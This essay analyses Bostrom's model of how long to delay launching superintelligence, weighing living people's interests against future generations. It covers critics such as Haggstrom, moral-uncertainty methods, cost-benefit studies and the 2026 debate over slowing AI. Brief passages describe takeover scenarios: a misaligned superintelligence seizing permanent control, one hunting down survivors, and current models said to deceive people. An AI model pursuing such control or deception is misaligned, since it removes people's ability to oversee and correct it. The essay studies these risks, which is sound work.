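People with low and high risks of death have conflicting interests in when to launch, which averaging over everyone alive obscures. In the model, a successful launch gives everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old already has that risk, so launching this year instead of next does not improve her chance of surviving the year. In the reference case, someone with a 5% chance of dying each year should accept a failure risk of up to 33% and would want to launch immediately.

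Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would bring the best launch date forward, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and many of them can't wait for a safer launch. He also considers the opposing idea that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. That would favour a later date, because the old would benefit little from a successful launch and the young would have the most to lose from a failed one.

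He rejects this idea because the drawbacks of old age come mostly from illness and isolation, which he assumes superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value staying alive even in poor health, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's life for a chance to live centuries longer.

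### AI accidents that leave survivors

The models mostly treat a failed launch as killing everyone. In a footnote, Bostrom defines the risk more generally as the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. Under this definition, a 20% chance that everyone dies counts the same as a 40% chance that half of humanity dies.

On this definition, an AI accident that killed 4 billion people would be half as bad as extinction if the survivors still received the longer lives. On the total view, it might destroy almost none of the future's value. By contrast, if a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, took permanent control but looked after people already alive, they might lose very little, while humanity could lose most of its potential. Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of launching a misaligned superintelligence may be even higher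 than 97%, since it might not kill everyone.

| What the failed launch does | Loss to living people, as a share of extinction | Loss on the total view, as a share of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | All | All |
| Kills half, and the rest live 1,400 years in a world with good prospects | Half | Almost none |
| Kills half and sets technology back a century | About 99% | 1% plus the residual loss |
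| Takes permanent control but cares well for living people | Little or none | Possibly most |

On the total view, the best launch date depends heavily on whether an accident is recoverable. Suppose every failed launch would kill half of humanity and set technology back a century, like the reference catastrophe. Waiting then trades a one-off chance of such a disaster for a 1% chance of one each year. Waiting is worthwhile only until the failure risk has fallen to about 10%, which takes 7 years instead of 53. The values of q and s barely affect this result as long as they are the same for both kinds of disaster. The best wait for living people stays at about 3 years when the actual death rate and the setback are counted, so most of the disagreement between the two views about timing would disappear.

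This is a reason to find out what a failed launch would be like as well as how likely it is. But survivors might not be able to rebuild. Muehlhauser pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could hunt them down.

### Whether the paper recommends haste

Bostrom left a wider analysis that would include future generations for later, and says it "might never get done". He also says the published analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

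Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom advances the bold claim that humanity should hurry but can retreat under criticism to the modest claim that hurrying follows if only living people count. Haggstrom also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other is published. He finds it appalling that an immediate launch is sometimes best in the models even at a 95% risk of extinction. Without discounting, the models give this result only if safety research achieves nothing.

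In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the present-generation view, all things considered. He thought it could be one component of a more plausible moral view. When ethics is complicated, he said, it is useful to work out the implications of one component at a time. He accepted that people might quote the paper carelessly. His defence of the method is sound, and the paper's title and abstract signal the restriction to living people. But the surgery comparison and the advice about harbours are easy to quote without that restriction, and the critics are right that they sound like advice to everyone.

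### What living people care about

A more substantial objection is that living people care about more than their own years of life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people now alive, and that concern for generations not yet born gives people a reason to wait that no opposing concern cancels. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that people don't want the world to end, but said this belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

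One reader tested how much concern for future generations would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all of them. In the reference case with Bostrom's death rate, this would extend the wait from 0.3 years to more than ten and reduce the failure risk at launch from 19% to 7%. Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference to the launch date because living people lose little at first by waiting longer than is best for them, as the risk falls almost as fast as the deaths add up.

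Another reader used the footnote about expected deaths to challenge the approach. In the reader's example, a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The simplest model rates this as equal to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, since it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom answered that he didn't mean 97% as an acceptable risk, only as the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that people who care about equality may object to such unequal outcomes.

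These replies explain why someone might judge the two cases differently. But they rely on considerations that the models leave out, so they also show how far a model's best date can be from the date people ought to choose.

Haggstrom's last complaint is about consent, since the patient in the surgery comparison decides for herself. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban and is too much to ask, but he thinks launching superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient can use an analysis of the risks to make her own decision, and that people can compare launch dates regardless of who ends up choosing. This answers the charge that he wants a central planner to decide, but it leaves open who may impose a 20% risk of death on billions of people who would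 refuse it.

### Repeated gambles and other ways to live longer

Another objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. In the simplest model, any generation should accept a gamble with a better than 3% chance of 1,400-year lives, even if failure would end humanity. If several generations had faced such gambles and followed this rule, humanity would probably be extinct by now. This doesn't change the calculation for people alive today, but it is a strong reason not to decide based on one generation's interests alone.

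The model does not postpone the launch forever, though another reader worried that it might, because people alive next year will also have about 40 years left. If it is best to wait three years today, two years of waiting will remain next year, because the failure risk will have fallen while the threshold stays the same. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a more realistic way that endless delay could happen. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put the launch off.

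Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom considers medical breakthroughs that arrive without it. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which matters a lot when life extension accounts for most of the benefit.

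In the reference case, suppose ordinary medicine had already reduced the yearly death risk to 1 in 1,400. Without the catastrophe, a launch would bring no gain in lifespan, so living people should wait for as long as research made the system any safer. With the catastrophe's deaths included, the best wait would be about 14 years, and preventing a recoverable catastrophe would be living people's only reason to launch at all.

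Other readers proposed preserving people's brains until technology could revive them. If everyone who died had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the effective death rate would halve and the wait would grow from 11 to about 18 years. Bostrom thought there was at least a somewhat decent chance that current methods preserve enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for living people.

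The models may also understate how bad failure could be. Some readers feared that a few powerful people would use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 49%. With Bostrom's death rate, the best wait in the reference case would rise from 0.3 to about 7 years.

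### Support for counting living people

In one of the friendlier replies, a reader argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medicine that could have saved them, and rejected any morality in which the interests of 10²³ potential people make those of everyone alive negligible. Opponents answered that failing to develop a cure is not the same as causing a disease. The reader compared a government forcing companies to pause with someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

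That comparison shows that blocking a treatment can be harmful, but it leaves out the danger to everyone else. A government may stop a surgeon whose operation has a 20% chance of killing the whole town.

Participants also disagreed about what governments value. Bostrom thought governments act more as if their goal were to help current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on the present population than on preventing climate change. His opponents pointed to plans for storing nuclear waste safely for centuries, and said that almost any politician would be horrified by universal infertility even if everyone now alive stayed happy. Both sides' observations seem correct, and suggest that most people give future generations some weight, but less than equal weight.

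The reader who compared a pause to coercing a surgeon admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk from AI being low. In the reference case, which uses the actual death rate and counts every loss to living people, launching immediately would be best for those people only if the chance of failure were already below about 15%.

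## Combining the two ways of counting

Someone who gives future generations partial weight will find a 3-year wait too short and a 53-year wait too long. Others are unsure which view is right. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 90% chance that the present-generation view is correct and a 10% chance that the total view is. If she always acts on the likelier view, the total view will never affect her decisions. Philosophers have proposed ways to give the less likely view some influence, and they lead to very different results.

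### What a year's delay has to achieve

Before she can combine the views, the minister needs to know what each would demand in return for a delay. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20% chance of failing if humanity launched it today. By the reasoning behind Binder's rule, a year's delay breaks even when:

**Required cut in AI risk = yearly loss from waiting × (1 − AI risk)**

On the total view, the yearly loss in the reference case is the one-in-10,000 chance of permanent collapse. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk from 20% to 19.992%. For living people, the yearly loss is about 1.8%, counting ordinary deaths, deaths in the catastrophe and the survivors' lost chance of treatment. They also live through the year of waiting, so a slightly smaller reduction in AI risk is enough to make the delay worthwhile for them.

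| Whose loss counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Required cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, s = 0 | 0.01% | 0.008 |
| Total view, s = 5% | 0.06% | 0.05 |
| Living people, ordinary deaths only | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| Living people, with catastrophe deaths and setback | 1.8% | 1.4 |
| Living people, Bostrom's death rate, no catastrophe | 2.5% | 2.0 |

If s is zero and all the losses to living people are counted, the two views give different answers only for delays that would cut the risk by between 0.008 and 1.4 percentage points a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year cuts it by about 1.9 points, which is above that range, so waiting is better on both views.

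### Expected moral value

One method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, the minister multiplies its value on each view by her credence in that view and adds the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

Combining the two views requires a common unit, and a year of life for someone now alive is a natural choice because it counts on both. With this unit, a 10% credence in the total view is equivalent to giving future people a tenth of the weight of living people. If humanity would otherwise number 8 billion for a billion years, a credence in the total view of about two in a million is therefore enough for the chance of no recovery to outweigh the deaths.

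Suppose the minister has a fund that could lower the catastrophe's yearly chance from 1% to 0.9%, saving an expected 4 million lives a year. The same money could instead pay for stores of seeds and manuals that lower q from 1% to 0.5%, which would save almost nobody now alive. The stores are five times as valuable on the total view, so she should fund them, even if her credence in that view were only one in a million.

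The total view also determines whether a year's delay to AI is justified. If her credence in that view is 10%, the required cut in risk is still 0.008 percentage points. The required cut reaches the midpoint between the two views' requirements only when her credence falls to about 1.4 in a million.

The main objection is that a view the minister barely believes can determine all her decisions, simply because the stakes are enormous on that view. On the supercluster figures, a credence of one in a billion billion would be enough. A defender can reply that small chances of great harm rightly guide other decisions, such as whether to board an unsafe plane. But a passenger knows how a crash compares with a missed flight, while neither moral view determines how its units compare with the other's. The minister could instead scale the views so that removing all AI risk is worth the same on each.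 The required cut would then be an average weighted by her credences, about 1.25 points, which is over 150 times the earlier answer. Because the answer depends so heavily on the choice of scale, the method is a weak basis for accepting decades of extra deaths.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom and Ord developed an alternative in which each view gets delegates in an imagined parliament in proportion to its credibility. The minister's parliament would have 90 delegates for living people and 10 for the total view. If the delegates voted without bargaining, the 90 would win every time. Bostrom suggested that they should bargain as if an option's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes wins. The majority then has a reason to make concessions.

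In the reference case, the 90 delegates would put most of the fund into preventing the catastrophe. The other 10 care far more about the stores and could probably secure some money for them by supporting prevention in return. The parliament would therefore divide the fund between prevention and stores, whereas maximizing expected moral value would mean spending it all on stores.

A one-year AI delay that cut the risk by 1.9 points would pass unanimously. If it cut the risk by only 1.2 points, the 10 would need to offer something, such as extra spending to make the catastrophe less likely during the delay. Halving the catastrophe's yearly chance would reduce the cut that living people require from 1.4 points to 1.0, so the delay would pass. A delay that cut the risk by only half a point would probably still fail, because each living person would lose an average of about 12 of an expected 1,120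 years, and this concession would not make up for that.

The main objection to the parliament is that its decisions depend on rules that don't follow from either view. The 90 have little reason to compromise if delegates vote on the delay alone, but the 10 have much more to trade if the vote also covers the next century's budgets. Real legislatures also work with somewhat arbitrary rules, so this objection seems less damaging for a government than the objection to expected moral value. But it means the parliament gives no exact answer to how long humanity should wait.

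### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

A government can justify a good deal of protection without settling the moral question. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate what the United States should spend if it counts only its own citizens' risk of death. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics, or about 17% combined.

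They then propose ten years of protective measures, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. To put a dollar value on the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

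| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in a decade | 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one | About 1% |
| Assumed cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the measures | Under $400 billion |

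About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if only the benefits to them are counted. The inputs are deliberately cautious. With a cut of 0.5 points, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The cut in risk is the least well-supported number, because Shulman and Thornley base it on judgement rather than measurement. However, the measures would break even if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the decade's risk. The calculation could also overstate the danger to citizens' lives. Ord's 10% for AI is a risk of existential catastrophe, which need not kill 5 billion people, and some AI takeovers might leave most people alive.

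Other omissions make the estimated benefits too low. The calculation leaves out foreigners' lives and any disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. The reference catastrophe kills 4 billion, so preventing it would add nothing to the $646 billion.

The method also leaves out nearly all of the long-term future. In a world of 9 billion people, killing everyone counts as only 1.8 times as bad as killing 5 billion, and the chance that survivors never recover makes no difference. Refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild therefore look like poor value. Shulman and Thornley would partly correct this by counting what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

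Economists can apply the total view in cost-benefit analysis by including benefits to all future generations. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) values all human generations equally, with no discounting in its main model, and considers a timescale of a million years. It is much harder to persuade voters to accept this approach than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care about the distant future should support the ordinary version, since no democracy would keep a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices from its citizens.

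They also think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and later ones add less. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a 1% risk overall. A monitoring network that halves the chance of catastrophe after the disease spreads removes half a percentage point. Safer research that halves the chance of spreading would also remove half a point by itself, but removes only a quarter of a point if the network already exists. The argument is convincing for measures that protect against the same danger, but less so for a long AI delay, which might achieve something that no cheap measure can. They acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures for diseases.

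For a short delay, ordinary cost-benefit analysis comes surprisingly close to the total view. At $7 million per life, cutting the risk that everyone dies by one percentage point is worth about $23 trillion to Americans. Townhall's opinion column *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It* (2026) cites an estimate that broader use of AI could save $200–360 billion a year in healthcare. A cut of about 0.016 points would justify losing the full $360 billion for a year, and a cut of 0.16 points would justify losing ten times as much. Living people in Bostrom's model require a much larger cut because they expect to gain centuries of life, whereas a finance ministry would normally assign no value to treatments that nobody has invented.

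### Measures that serve present and future people

In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) accepts that the distant future matters greatly but asks how much protection against catastrophe depends on persuading people of that. Many people are hard to persuade. One study he cites found that people discount lives saved a century from now at 8% a year, so one life saved today counts as much as about 2,200 saved then.

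Baum first answers that almost all known threats could strike soon, so preventing them helps people alive today. He also answers that many protective measures bring other benefits. Better public health systems save lives in ordinary outbreaks, food stockpiles help in smaller disasters, and efficient buildings reduce emissions and fuel bills. Planners can also add protection to work already under way, for instance by including a refuge in a space mission that a government wants for science or prestige.

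Baum surveys threats and remedies and concludes that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the distant future. He doesn't measure that share and leaves that to later research. His exceptions include permanently blockading island nations against disease and abandoning a dangerous technology. Giving up AI could mean losing its help with many other problems, and he thinks that sacrifice may be justifiable only for the sake of the distant future.

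In the reference case, Baum's approach favours preventing the catastrophe itself, because it threatens 4 billion living people as well as the long-term future. Prevention also makes waiting for safer AI easier to justify on both views. If the catastrophe could no longer happen, a year's delay would need to cut AI risk by only 0.6 points to be worthwhile for living people, and by almost nothing on the total view.

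Both views also support AI safety research that doesn't delay the launch. In expectation, reducing the risk from 20% to 19% this way gives each living person 14 more years of life and secures another 1% of the long-term future. People could still disagree about who should pay for the research.

### The dispute over slowing AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safer. He says this is different from halting technical progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

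Amodei's request is modest on either view, and both views support it if he is right about what the extra time would achieve. At a 20% risk, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by 1.4 percentage points to benefit living people, and a two-year delay by about 2.8. Amodei gives no figures, but he expects a great reduction, and a cut of less than 3 points out of 20 would hardly count as one.

He is optimistic mainly because researchers can now study models that act coherently in the world and deceive people to a significant degree, which makes them a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could do little of either. This is a plausible reason to expect faster progress than before, but it doesn't establish that a year's work would remove a tenth of the risk.

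Estimates of the risk vary widely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. Neither estimate is for a single launch, but they show how the level of risk changes what a delay must achieve. At a 10% risk, living people should accept a year's delay only if it removes about a sixth of the danger, while at 50%, removing a sixtieth would be enough.

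Amodei also recognises that waiting can do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Townhall warns that a slowdown could delay diagnoses and keep useful tools from patients, but most of its examples are tools that already exist, such as the 1,614 medical devices using AI that American regulators had authorised by June 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that people could keep using today's models even if companies stopped building stronger ones, and that these models could still transform medicine. So only the deaths that stronger models would have prevented count against a slowdown.

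Supporters of a slowdown also appeal mostly to living people. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". That accusation doesn't depend on any claim about the billions of years that might follow. An argument from future generations would matter much more in a dispute over a delay of decades.

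Such a dispute has already begun. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected the comparison of AI to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster and said the right choices could make the risks "very small". It also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, and to resume slowly if China proves determined to race ahead.

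Lifland's position is stronger unless safety research is extraordinarily productive. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two years would reduce a 20% risk to about 16%. Reaching 1% in two years would require removing more than three-quarters of the remaining risk each year. At a tenth per year, reaching 1% would take nearly 30 years. A delay that long would be worthwhile on the total view, but living people should refuse it on the reference numbers.

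Some opponents fear that a pause would never really end. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment now drives much of AI progress and would be hard to revive once it collapsed, and warns that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". If a one-year pause had a 1% chance of preventing superintelligence forever, it would need to cut the AI risk by an extra 0.8 points on either view. But by the post's own account, better computer chips would still allow slower progress, so a long delay seems more likely than a permanent one. A 1% chance of a fifty-year delay would raise the requirement by about half a point for living people and by only 0.004 points on the total view.

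Rivalry between countries is harder to dismiss on either view. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Suppose a one-year delay by careful developers would reduce their own risk by 1.9 percentage points, but would also create a 10% chance that a rival launched first with a 40% risk of failure. The added danger would be about 2 points, which would cancel the benefit for both living people and future generations.
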